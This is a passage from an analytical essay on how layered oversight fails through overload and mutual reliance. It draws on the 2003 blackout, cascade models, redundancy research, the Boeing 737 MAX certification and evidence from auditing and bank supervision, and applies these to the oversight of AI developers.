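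Power that could no longer use the three lines moved to smaller ones serving Cleveland and Akron and overloaded them, and 16 of those eventually failed. At 16:05:57 another major line, Sammis–Star, disconnected while carrying more than 120 per cent of its rating. After that nobody could stop the cascade. Automatic relays are meant to disconnect a line when it has a short circuit, but many also disconnected healthy lines in response to the surge of power. Each disconnection protected one line but pushed more power onto the rest. By 16:13 the grid had lost more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants.

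As at Fukushima, a common cause and a cascade occurred in the same disaster. The people watching the grid also failed, but because they had lost their alarms, not because the failing lines had given them too much work. FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14, and incoming data overflowed its memory. The computer running it failed at 14:41. A backup took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. For more than an hour, nobody in the control room realised that the alarms had stopped. When a neighbouring company, American Electric Power, phoned to ask about a line that had briefly disconnected, FirstEnergy's operators saw no alarm and did not follow up.

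The Midwest Independent System Operator was supposed to watch FirstEnergy's network from outside, but an analyst there had turned off a monitoring program's automatic updates to fix an error, forgotten to turn them back on, and gone to lunch. Missing information about another line then caused further trouble, and the program was not fully working again until two minutes before the cascade. FirstEnergy's own monitoring and the outside monitoring failed on the same afternoon largely by coincidence.

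FirstEnergy could still have contained the damage by cutting off some of its customers, which engineers call load shedding. The task force concluded that dropping 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line failed could have averted the blackout. An overloaded regulator can similarly set aside minor cases openly. This is less dangerous than silently leaving cases unread, because others know that nobody has checked the cases set aside.

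### How much spare capacity is enough

Power companies already had a rule against cascades. Under the N−1 criterion, operators must run the grid so that it would survive the loss of any single line or generator. After a loss, they have at most 30 minutes to make the grid ready for the next. When the first of the three lines failed at 15:05, FirstEnergy's network no longer met this standard, but its operators didn't know and did nothing. The second line failed about 26 minutes later, so even a company that obeyed the rule could have been too slow if it had used the full 30 minutes.

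Some parts of the grid must survive two losses at once. Operators may apply this stricter rule around a large city, or where two lines share towers and one lightning strike could disable both. The number of losses to prepare for therefore depends partly on whether components share a weakness.

How much spare capacity would such a rule demand? Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, studied this with simulated networks of about 5,000 points, or nodes. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest route, and a node's load *L* is the number of routes that pass through it. Its capacity is

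*C* = (1 + α)*L*,

where α is the tolerance parameter. If α is 0.2, each node can carry 20 per cent more than its normal load. The researchers then removed one node, let the traffic find new routes, removed every node that was now above capacity, and repeated the process until no more failed.

The results depended heavily on how evenly the network spread its load. When every node had exactly three links, removing one caused no cascade even with a tolerance of only 0.05. When a few nodes had far more links than the rest, removing one of the busiest at a tolerance of 0.2 shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others. Even with double the capacity at every node, the largest connected part of the network still shrank by more than 20 per cent. Removing a node at random usually did little harm. Motter and Lai concluded that a large cascade requires both an uneven spread of load and the loss of a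 heavily loaded node.

In the example with 100 problems, all 100 normally reach the first layer, 10 reach the second and two reach the third. Two problems would escape if the third layer stopped work entirely, five if the second did, and 79 if the first did. A government that can afford to protect only one layer from collapse should probably choose the first, the company's own staff, provided that they really do find most of the problems.

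The second layer in the example has a tolerance of 1, meaning it can handle twice its normal load. The slip from 90 to 60 at the first layer quadruples the second layer's load, which would take a tolerance of 3 to absorb. Spare capacity that is adequate for a layer's own busy months may be far too small when a neighbouring layer fails. A regulator therefore needs to know how much work companies do themselves before it can judge how much spare capacity it needs.

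A strict N−1 rule for oversight would be extremely expensive. To survive the complete loss of the first layer, the second would need capacity for 100 cases even in years when only 10 arrived, and the third would need capacity for 20. Ten problems would still escape, because spare capacity doesn't make the checks better at catching them.

Spare capacity can have a drawback once a cascade starts. Dobson and colleagues gave each of 1,000 components a small safety margin by lowering the maximum starting load. The chance that nothing failed rose from 0.37 to 0.90, but the largest cascades became slightly more likely than the model would otherwise predict. Lowering the maximum had narrowed the range of starting loads, so the load each failure added to the remaining components was a larger share of that range. The effect was small and doesn't justify running regulators without reserves.

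### Where the comparison with a power grid breaks down

A problem that a company misses may not reach anyone else, whereas the current from a failed power line shifts to the other available lines. Suppose that only half of the 40 problems missed by the first layer in the example come to anyone's attention. The second layer receives 20, finds 16 and passes on four, of which the third finds two. No layer is overloaded, but 22 problems escape: the 20 that nobody noticed and the two that the third layer missed. That is three more than when all 40 moved on and overloaded the later layers.

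So overload is not always a bad sign. Better reporting of problems would add to a regulator's load but might still reduce harm. In the example, reporting the 20 hidden problems would overload both later layers, but three fewer problems would escape.

A layer can also do only part of another layer's work. In CASCADE, every failure adds the same load to every surviving component, and one component's load is much like another's. Oversight work, however, changes form as it moves between layers, as described in the first section, and may take longer. If each case took the second layer twice as much effort after the first weakened, the second layer could examine only 10 of the 40 problems and would find eight. The third would still find five, and 27 would escape.

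These differences make the amount of transferred load very uncertain, but the next layer can still be overloaded. If that layer has a limit and some of the missed problems reach it, enough additional cases will fill it. Transferring load is therefore still distinct from overloading the next layer, and more spare capacity still doesn't help with work that layer cannot do.

An overseer's capacity can also grow during an overload. A power grid can collapse within minutes, before its owners can build more lines, but regulators have months or years, and a scandal may persuade legislators to give them more money or new powers. Suppose that the second layer in the example starts with room for 20 cases and adds room for five more each year. The number of escapes would fall from 19 in the first year to 15, 11 and 7 in the next three, and to four in the fifth. That growth would end the overload but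 not undo the harm from the first four years, when 52 problems would have escaped, compared with 16 if the added capacity had been there from the start.

The speed of change matters more in AI oversight than in the CASCADE model, which Dobson and colleagues deliberately built without accounting for the time between failures. A regulator might have time to respond to a slow decline in company safety work but not to a sudden cut, especially if it learns of the cut only through accidents.

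The results for large networks are the hardest to apply to AI oversight. With 1,000 components, a small rise in average load can turn cascades that soon stop into ones in which nearly everything fails. With three components, the change is gradual. The chance of total failure is 0.016 when each failure adds 0.1 to the load on each of the others, 0.1 when it adds 0.3, and 0.223 (from the model's extended formula) when it adds 0.5. These figures don't justify claiming that AI oversight has a tipping point.

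Counting every regulator, evaluator and newspaper as a separate component would give a larger network, but CASCADE assumes identical components, and these would be very different from one another. Their starting loads would not be independent either, since the release of a major AI model could give many of them more work at once. Motter and Lai's tolerance figures depend just as closely on the assumption that traffic takes the shortest route between nodes. Their broader point about uneven loads is useful here mainly because the example with 100 problems leads to the same conclusion without a network.

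CASCADE is also weak evidence for overload because its "load" need not be a physical quantity. Dobson and colleagues explain that it can stand for any way in which one failure makes another more likely. That makes the model easy to apply to institutions, but *p* could then represent lobbying or lost information just as well as extra cases. Someone who fitted the model to a history of failed oversight and found a large *p* would still need records of each layer's caseload to show that work had moved. Such records are more likely to exist for the long-established supervisors of banks and workplaces than for the overseers of AI.

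## How layers come to rely on each other and check less

A layer relies on another when it checks less because it trusts the other to check. This reliance can do damage while every layer still seems to be working, which is earlier than overload, since overload starts only when a layer leaves its work undone. For example, a regulator that trusts a company's test reports may send fewer inspectors, and nobody will notice any harm as long as the reports are good.

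### Sagan's three routes

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials rushed to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards could make the sites less secure, and gave three ways this might happen.

Adding a protection can also add a new way for the whole system to fail. A second engine keeps an aircraft flying if the first one stops, but it could also catch fire and destroy the plane. A new guard might be working for the attackers. In AI, an outside evaluator with access to an unreleased model is one more place somebody could steal it from.

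People may also make less effort because they know others are on duty, which Sagan calls social shirking. Managers who feel well protected may take on more dangerous work, which he calls overcompensation. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, the design researcher Don Norman (2004) applies the idea of shirking to NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had helped review the spacecraft. Norman suspects the number of reviewers was part of the problem, but this is a guess, since nobody repeated the reviews with fewer people.

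How much shirking would it take for an extra guard to do harm? Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examined Sagan's own illustration. A lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of every member of the force. Bunn compared this with versions in which each addition cuts everybody's effectiveness by a fixed proportion instead. If the force succeeds whenever at least one guard does, and the guards otherwise act independently, the chances of success are as follows:

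| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's version, the third guard does slightly more harm than good, and six guards provide no protection. With proportional shirking, extra guards help for longer and protection never collapses. Bunn finds this more plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently don't believe that guards become useless after the first few. He also suggests that more guards could make each one more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, but they might stay if they had enough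 colleagues beside them.

Nobody had published data on how strong these effects were. Without it, Sagan's argument shows that extra protection can backfire, but not that it usually does.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated the three routes on a computer, with managers who hire more guards whenever security falls short. Infiltration made security worse because the number of guards outgrew the managers' ability to control them. Shirking alone wasted money but didn't make security worse in the long run. That result depends on each guard staying at least 55 per cent effective however many others there are, so that twice the necessary number of guards provides at least 110 per cent of the necessary protection. If effectiveness could fall to zero, as it does in Sagan's version, hiring might never close the gap. Overcompensation alone did not backfire, though over a longer period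 managers kept adding risky facilities until the guards could no longer protect them all.

### Decay that nobody sees

Shirking requires people to know about the other checks. Jens Rasmussen, an engineer who studied industrial accidents at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, described how protections can decay even when nobody is consciously relying on anyone else.

When a system has several protections, a fault in one of them usually has no visible effect. Rasmussen, in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, called this the fallacy of defence in depth. He contrasted it with driving through Paris in rush hour, where drivers survive because they see their mistakes at once and correct them. A maintenance worker who leaves a backup pump disconnected sees no effect, so the error remains, perhaps for years, until other faults combine with it.

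Suppose three protections each work for ten years on average before failing, and fail independently. If staff take a month to find and repair each fault, each protection is out of action for one month in every 121, and all three are out together for about one month in 1.8 million. If each fault goes unnoticed for two years, each protection is out for one-sixth of the time, and all three are out together for one month in 216. Each protection still lasts ten years on average before failing, but the share of time when all three are out is about 8,000 times greater. This is why Rasmussen expected more benefit from finding hidden errors sooner than from making them rarer.

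In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) added an explanation of why the errors accumulate in one direction. Managers want lower costs and workers want less effort, and both can see at once whether a shortcut saves money or time. They can't see how much it reduces safety, because that depends on what other people have done to the other protections. Each person may make a sensible local decision while the organisation drifts towards an accident. Rasmussen traced this pattern in the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, where the people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers and timetable had all reduced the margin of safety without seeing how their decisions combined.

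He also drew a map of the shipping industry that looks much like three layers of oversight. Insurers, national authorities and classification societies, which certify ships, were all supposed to restrain shipowners. But in the depressed market of the 1980s, competition made the insurers and authorities ineffective, and shipowners gained influence over the classification societies. Owners and classification societies then failed to keep legislators properly informed. Anyone who saw only that a ship was certified and insured would have thought that several parties had checked it.

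Rasmussen expected a separate safety department to be among the first things cut when money is short, because its success produces no visible results. His account implies the same risk for safety teams inside AI companies. Managers may be especially tempted to cut such a team if outside evaluators and regulators are still at work. Rasmussen's remedy was to show decision-makers how much margin remained, for example by measuring the condition of each protection separately.

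Most of his evidence comes from accident investigations, which can make drift look harder to avoid than it is. Investigators rarely visit organisations that noticed their protections decaying and repaired them.

### Experiments on double checking

Psychologists can measure reliance directly by comparing people who check something alone with people who know that someone else has checked it. Their term for the loss of effort in a team is social loafing.

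In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked students to look for defects in 320 pictures of circuit boards. One group worked alone. The other was given boards with defects already marked in red, supposedly by a robot. The robot only appeared to inspect the boards, and the researchers had prepared the marks. Each quarter of the pictures contained 24 defects. All of them were marked in the first three quarters, but five were left unmarked in the last.

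Students working alone found 4.23 of those five on average, while those working after the robot found 3.30. Yet both groups uncovered about the same area of each picture, spent about as long on it and reported similar effort. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students working after the robot kept looking but stopped paying full attention. An auditor who checked only the time spent or the amount of material covered would have seen no difference between the groups.

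The result is fairly weak. It is based on 42 students and five defects, and the reported *p*-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test on the same statistic would give about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

A later study with pairs of people gives a more encouraging picture. In Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, participants searched 320 images, made to resemble breast scans, for a hidden letter. In one of its two experiments, the second person in each pair saw marks that supposedly came from the first. Again the marks were reliable for three-quarters of the images and then stopped, leaving nine targets unmarked. These were the results:

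| | Seconds per image | Unmarked targets found, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 7.62 | 3.21 |
| First of a pair | 8.89 | 4.00 |
| Second of a pair | 7.02 | 3.05 |
| Both together | 16.04 | 6.06 |

People in second position searched for significantly less time than those in first position, but not significantly less than people working alone. Those in first position, who knew that a partner would see their marks, worked slightly longer than the solo group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Together, the pairs found nearly twice as many targets as one person did. In the other experiment, where partners did not see each other's results, Cymek found no loafing in either position, and these pairs did about as well as those who could see marks.

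Some earlier experiments had found much more loafing. When participants also had other tasks, those in second position checked substantially less. In one study, two people monitoring an automated chemical plant at the same time made no more checks between them than one person alone. Cymek suspects that a heavier workload may encourage people to rely on a partner, but nobody has yet separated its effect from other differences between the experiments. If she is right, overload and reliance could reinforce each other, because an overseer with too many cases would be most tempted to accept somebody else's answer.

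It is hard to know how far this applies to institutions. A regulator decides how much to check through budgets, hiring and legal duties, and those decisions can be challenged in a way that one person's wandering attention can't. We can therefore infer very little about regulators from the effect sizes in these experiments. But the conditions that favour loafing exist in institutions too. A checker sees an earlier result, finds it right time after time, and knows that nobody will be able to tell who missed the error that mattered. Institutions may also recover more slowly. A student who stops trusting the robot can look properly at the next picture, whereas a regulator that has let its engineers go may need years to replace them.

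### How voluntary measures can forestall law

A company's good behaviour can also discourage others from setting up a check. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett analysed this in the case of industrial pollution in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). Citizens could campaign for a law, but organising a campaign is expensive. If companies voluntarily clean up somewhat, the remaining benefit of a law may not justify a campaign.

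In simplified form, let *B* be what the law would be worth to the citizens, *V* what the companies' voluntary measures are already worth to them, and *K* the cost of campaigning. Citizens campaign only if

*B* − *V* > *K*.

If the law is worth 10 to citizens and the campaign costs them 4, voluntary measures worth 6 are enough to prevent the campaign. The citizens are no worse off, since a campaign would also have left them with 10 − 4 = 6, and the companies avoid a stricter law. Maxwell and colleagues concluded that such self-regulation can leave everybody better off. They also found that American companies reduced toxic emissions more in states where conservation groups had more members, which suggests that the threat of a law made them act.

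So voluntary measures that forestall a law are not necessarily a trick. The argument does assume, however, that citizens can tell what the measures are worth and that the measures last. Suppose that the companies later cut theirs from 6 to 2. A law would now bring the citizens an extra 8, and at the old cost of 4 they would campaign for it. But if the campaigners have gone home and their expertise has gone with them, starting again might cost 9, and then nobody would. Pollution is also easier to measure than the care with which a developer tests an AI model, so *V* is more doubtful in AI. (Voluntary measures can help the state as well, since some laws on AI build on developers' own safety frameworks.)

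### The case for overlap

The political scientist Martin Landau took almost the opposite view from Sagan in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He argued that duplication can make a government more reliable than any of its parts, as it does in engineering, provided that the parts fail independently. Reformers of his time regarded two agencies with the same job as waste. Landau saw the American constitution as a design that uses duplication in this way, with its separate branches, two legislative chambers and two levels of government. Overlap also allows one body to take over when another breaks down.

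Both arguments can be right, because they make different assumptions about how people respond to a backup. Suppose a company's own checks miss 10 per cent of dangerous problems. If a regulator misses 20 per cent of what reaches it, the share that both miss falls to 2 per cent. If the regulator relies heavily on the company and misses 70 per cent, the share is 7 per cent, which is poor value for money but better than having no regulator. As long as the company keeps up its own work, the share can't rise above 10 per cent, however little the regulator checks.

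The danger begins when the company relaxes as well. If its checks now miss 40 per cent because managers expect the regulator to catch the rest, and the regulator misses 70 per cent because it trusts the company, 28 per cent get through. With *m* for the company's original rate of misses, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ for the two rates after both sides have adjusted, adding the regulator reduces the share of problems that escape only if

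*m*₁ × *m*₂ < *m*.

A company would have to take far more risk to cancel out the benefit of a good second check. If the regulator really cuts the escape rate for dangerous problems from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, the company must create more than five times as many of them before more escape than at the start. If the regulator cuts the rate only to 7 per cent, an increase of about 43 per cent is enough.

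Whether Landau or Sagan is right therefore depends mainly on whether the first layer keeps checking as carefully once a second exists. The experiment with pairs offers some hope, because people did not slacken when a partner would see their work. A company may likewise take more care if it expects a competent regulator to examine its tests and hold it responsible for what they missed. It has less reason to take care if it can later use the regulator's approval as an excuse. The regulator also needs some evidence that does not come from the company.

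### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new aircraft design, but it has never had enough engineers to check every part itself. For decades, it has therefore formally handed some of its checks to the manufacturers it regulates, an arrangement called delegated oversight.

Before 2009, the FAA appointed individual engineers at Boeing to act on its behalf, and they reported directly to the agency. From 2009, Boeing selected and managed these employees itself. Around the time of the 737 MAX there were roughly 1,500 of them, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised their work.

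The Boeing 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. A single faulty sensor could set it off repeatedly. This happened on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in October 2019. It found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved in certifying it, to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. Boeing had spread information about the software across several documents and never presented it to the agency as one complete function. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

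The US House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond to an unexpected MCAS activation within about four seconds. In a simulator test years before the crashes, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds, and he described the result as catastrophic. Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about the test, but the agency did not hear of it. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents in this role said they perceived undue pressure.

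The case combines two of Sagan's routes. The FAA checked less because it relied on Boeing's staff, and Boeing accepted a riskier design because it counted on pilots as the backup. Reliance does not explain everything, since the House committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, which is closer to capture. The supervising office was also small, so it may have missed some things because it was overloaded. The FAA had delegated work to Boeing partly because it was short of staff.

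Delegation may have worked for a time. Between February 2009 and April 2018, no passenger died in an accident on a scheduled flight by an American airline. Good delegated checks would produce that record, but Rasmussen would also expect it while hidden errors accumulated. The FAA could not tell from the record alone which was happening.

The FAA took back some of the work. In 2019 its own inspectors began issuing the airworthiness certificate, which clears an individual aircraft to fly, for each new MAX. They began doing the same for the 787 in 2022. A law passed in December 2020 gave the agency more control over the Boeing employees who act on its behalf.

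On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair without recording the removal. In 2025 the board mainly blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight of its workers, but also criticised the FAA for failing to make Boeing fix a recurring problem with removed parts.

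FAA inspectors had been certifying every new MAX for four years by then, including this one. Taking back the final check did not help, because the cabin wall covered the place where the bolts were missing and nothing in the paperwork showed the problem. Someone would have had to watch the work in the factory to catch the fault. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told the US Senate in June 2024 that the agency had been too hands-off before the accident and had relied too much on auditing paperwork instead of inspecting. The FAA put more inspectors into the factories and limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month. The cap put more pressure on Boeing than an extra audit would have, because the company could not raise production until the FAA was satisfied.

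The agency has since handed some checks back to Boeing. In September 2025 it allowed the company to resume issuing certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with the FAA. It said this would free inspectors to spend more time watching production. The alternating weeks also let the FAA compare Boeing's decisions with its own, which it could not do when it delegated the whole task. In October 2025 the agency raised the cap to 42 a month.

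### Could more rules mean less control?

Boeing's regulator had delegated too much and checked too little. Frimpong (2026) describes a different danger for AI in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*. He proposes that growing regulation may make an organisation's oversight of AI more visible while weakening its actual control, meaning its ability to change an AI system, stop it or decide where people use it.

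Frimpong describes several ways this could happen. For example, new rules may lead a bank to divide responsibility for an AI lending system among its lawyers, compliance staff, data managers and engineers, until nobody clearly has the power to switch it off. The bank may also set up an ethics committee that reassures regulators and investors but can't veto anything. It may buy the system from an outside supplier and remain answerable for the decisions of a model it can't inspect or alter. Frimpong calls a fourth mechanism authority paralysis.

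The committee without a veto is the most relevant to reliance. A regulator that sees a committee, a policy and a stack of audit reports may reasonably decide to scrutinise other organisations instead, and the organisation's managers may feel that someone is handling safety. Both would then be relying on very little actual checking.

This remains a hypothesis. Frimpong supports it with existing theories of organisations and earlier research on how hard it is to assign responsibility for AI systems, but he does not test it. He calls his propositions exploratory and does not claim that the effect occurs everywhere. His examples are mostly organisations that use AI, such as banks and hospitals, whereas a company that builds its own models has much more control over them. The causes are also difficult to separate. Banks buy models from suppliers because building them is expensive, and they would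 probably lose some control that way even if nobody regulated AI.

A test would need to measure control separately from paperwork. Researchers could time how long an organisation takes to shut down a faulty AI system before and after a new rule applies to it, and compare the change with that in similar organisations the rule doesn't cover. If the regulated organisations produced more documents and became slower to act while the others did not, that would be the first real evidence for Frimpong's claim. If the regulated organisations became faster, the extra committees would have been worth having.

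## What happened in auditing, workplaces and banking when a layer weakened

Older industries have better records than AI of what other overseers do when one of them weakens. American newspapers have closed, a giant audit firm has collapsed, and bank supervisors log the hours they spend on each bank. These cases give some idea of whether the other overseers take on the neglected work, run out of time or leave it undone.

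### When the local newspaper closes

The *Rocky Mountain News*, a Denver newspaper, broke the story of fraud at Qwest, a telephone company based in the city. A year later the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, took action against Qwest. The newspaper closed in 2009. In *When the local newspaper leaves town*, Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022) studied how companies behave after a local newspaper closes.

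The study covered 33 daily newspapers that closed between 2003 and 2015. Using a database of penalties from 44 federal agencies, it compared the three years before each closure with the three years after for every factory, shop or office in an affected county. It then subtracted the change at facilities in the same state whose counties had not lost a paper. This method, called difference-in-differences, keeps a statewide crackdown from being mistaken for an effect of the closure.

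Violations rose by 1.1 per cent after a closure and penalties by 15.2 per cent. Both figures are hard to interpret because the researchers measured changes in the logarithm of one plus the number of violations, and of one plus the dollars in penalties. Most facilities have no violations in a given year, and going from none to one raises the penalty measure far more than the violation measure. One extra violation a year for every 63 facilities, with a typical penalty of $15,000, would raise the two measures by about 1.1 and 15 per cent. The offences therefore may not have become more serious, although Heese and colleagues suggest they did. On this reading, a typical closure led to about two extra violations over three years among some 41 facilities, which would otherwise have had about 20.

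A failing local economy could both close a newspaper and lead companies to break rules. To rule this out, the researchers used the spread of Craigslist, a classified advertising website, which took revenue from newspapers wherever it arrived but had no obvious effect on safety in nearby factories. Newspaper closures that followed its arrival also led to more violations.

Other overseers appear to have only partly taken over the newspapers' work. Heese and colleagues found no clear effect where other local newspapers remained, which suggests that those newspapers filled the gap. (It is unclear how many newspapers that takes, because the text describes the badly affected counties as having one newspaper and the appendix as having up to three.) The state did not obviously step in, as there was no significant change in inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the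 federal agency for workplace safety. Federal agencies did penalise the extra violations in the data, so some of the load reached them, but nothing suggests that they were overloaded.

*When the Headlines Fade, the Story Goes On*, a study of how the decline of local papers affects companies' social responsibility work, offers more hopeful evidence about substitutes. Journalists in the study said that national newspapers, financial analysts and rating agencies can do some of what local papers did. But this evidence concerns good works, which companies want people to hear about. Executives in the study described looking for other ways to stay visible, whereas companies do not help rating agencies discover their safety violations.

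### What a press release can replace

OSHA can't inspect every workplace, so it also tries to deter violations through publicity. Under a policy that began in 2009, it sent a press release to local media and trade publications whenever a company's fine reached $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*. A company fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first would get a press release. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the fine.

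Publicity about one facility led other facilities to comply substantially better and have fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.

OSHA would still need inspectors, because each press release describes a violation that an inspector has already found. Johnson also found evidence that employers improved because they feared costly reactions from their workers. The publicity therefore depended on two groups outside the state, journalists to report it and workers to respond to it. The American Economic Association, whose journal published the study, notes that weaker unions and struggling local news outlets might make press releases less effective.

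A newspaper closure could therefore add to a regulator's load, by leaving it more violations to find, and also reduce its capacity, by weakening one of its cheapest ways of preventing them. If each press release lost a tenth of its effect, OSHA would need roughly 21 more inspections per release to compensate. Neither study measured the two effects together, and Johnson's result alone shows only that a regulator and the press can accomplish much more together than the regulator could alone.

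### When other overseers look harder

The audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the scandal over its client Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used this forced change of auditors to estimate how much fraud normally goes unnoticed.

Researchers counted frauds that had begun before 30 November 2001 and came to light afterwards. Since these frauds were already under way, the change of auditor could have affected only their discovery. According to the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*, three times as much fraud came to light at Andersen's former clients as at companies that had used other auditors. New auditors, regulators, investors and journalists were all examining Andersen's former clients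 more closely.

Let *f* be the share of companies committing fraud, *d* the chance that a fraud normally comes to light, and *s* the chance under this extra scrutiny. If *f* is the same in both groups, the share of companies with a detected fraud is *fd* in one and *fs* in the other, so

*d*/*s* = 1/3.

Close scrutiny can find at most all frauds, so *s* is at most 1 and *d* is at most one-third. Dyck and colleagues estimate that about 10 per cent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. Among 1,000 such companies, about 100 would be committing fraud, and at most about 33 of those frauds would come to light.

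The calculation fails if Andersen's clients were already more likely than other companies to commit fraud. If they were twice as likely, the same threefold difference would be consistent with a normal detection rate as high as two-thirds. The estimate would also be too pessimistic if the people looking for fraud were so busy with Andersen's clients that they neglected other companies.

Even so, this is good evidence that layers can compensate for one another, because other overseers looked harder after an important outside check failed. But the failure was very public. Overseers knew which companies had used Andersen and therefore where to look, whereas a gradual decline in the quality of its audits would not have shown them. The compensation also came late, since some of these frauds had already been running under Andersen.

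The result also makes caseloads harder to interpret. If closer scrutiny can triple the number of frauds detected, regulators may see many more cases even though companies are behaving no worse. Anyone using a regulator's caseload to show that work had moved from another layer would first have to rule out closer scrutiny as the cause.

The people formally responsible for finding fraud are often not the ones who find it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that detection relied on employees, the media and industry regulators rather than mainly on investors, auditors or the SEC. People were significantly more likely to expose a fraud if they had access to information or stood to receive a reward.

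### When companies promise to police themselves

Regulators can also reduce their load by letting companies look for their own violations. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short studied facilities that joined a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) programme of this kind. According to Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008), they found that these facilities had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution and that regulators scrutinised them less. They found strong evidence of both effects at facilities with clean records, but none at those with a history of problems.

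Reliance seems to have worked in this case. The regulators relaxed their scrutiny where the promises were credible, which should have left them more time for everyone else.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied what makes companies keep promises to regulate themselves, using a sample of industrial facilities under the federal Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

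Failure might therefore spread from the state to companies without overloading anyone at first. If a regulator cut its inspections, some companies might stop keeping their promises, and their violations would then add to the work of a regulator with fewer inspectors. But Short and Toffel compared facilities under different degrees of surveillance, and did not observe what happened after a regulator withdrew. Their comparison is also less convincing than one based on a cutoff or a newspaper closure, because regulators choose whom to watch, and the facilities they watch closely may differ from others in ways that also affect whether they keep their promises.

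### When supervisors run out of hours

Bank supervisors provide the most direct evidence on overload, because their employer records their work. In *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2022) used the hours of supervisors at the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, to estimate a structural model. Such a model describes mathematically how people make a decision, and researchers use it to infer what people value from the choices they actually make.

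The basic logic is that supervisors have a fixed number of hours to divide among many banks. For bank *i*, let *w* be the importance they attach to its safety and *r* the reduction in risk from one more hour there. If an extra hour does less good the more hours a bank already receives, the best division is one in which

*w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ = λ

for every bank that receives any time. Otherwise, moving an hour from one bank to another would help. The number λ is what economists call a shadow cost, and it measures how valuable one extra hour would be. When several banks run into trouble together, *r* rises at those banks and so does λ. Supervisors then take hours from banks whose condition has not changed at all.

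Eisenbach and colleagues found that supervision significantly reduces the risk a bank poses, and that supervisors were especially short of time around the financial crisis. In a post for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Eisenbach (2016) explained that when distress requires more hours, supervisors give less attention to small banks but not to large ones. After 2008, supervisors shifted their time further towards large banks, which increased average risk across all banks.

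This supports the middle version of the claim, that extra load leads an overseer to neglect other work. Some of the load probably came from failures of corporate oversight, since a bank's managers and board are supposed to keep it out of trouble, but a recession can also put well-run banks in difficulty. Supervisors may still have been right to attend to very large banks first, even if the average bank became riskier, because the collapse of a very large bank can damage the whole economy.

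Eisenbach and colleagues compared actual outcomes with their model's predictions under other budgets, rather than with an ordinary comparison group, so a mistake in the model would carry over into the results. They also tracked risk at the neglected banks but not its effect on other overseers, so it remains unknown whether auditors or depositors then had more to deal with, as a cascade would require.

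### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which mainly served technology companies and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023. The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own role seven weeks later. In a covering letter, Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" but also blamed supervisors for not acting forcefully enough.

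The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of that review provides most of this sequence:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | The hours scheduled for supervising SVB fall by more than 40 per cent |
| November 2021 | Supervisors issue six findings about how SVB would meet withdrawals |
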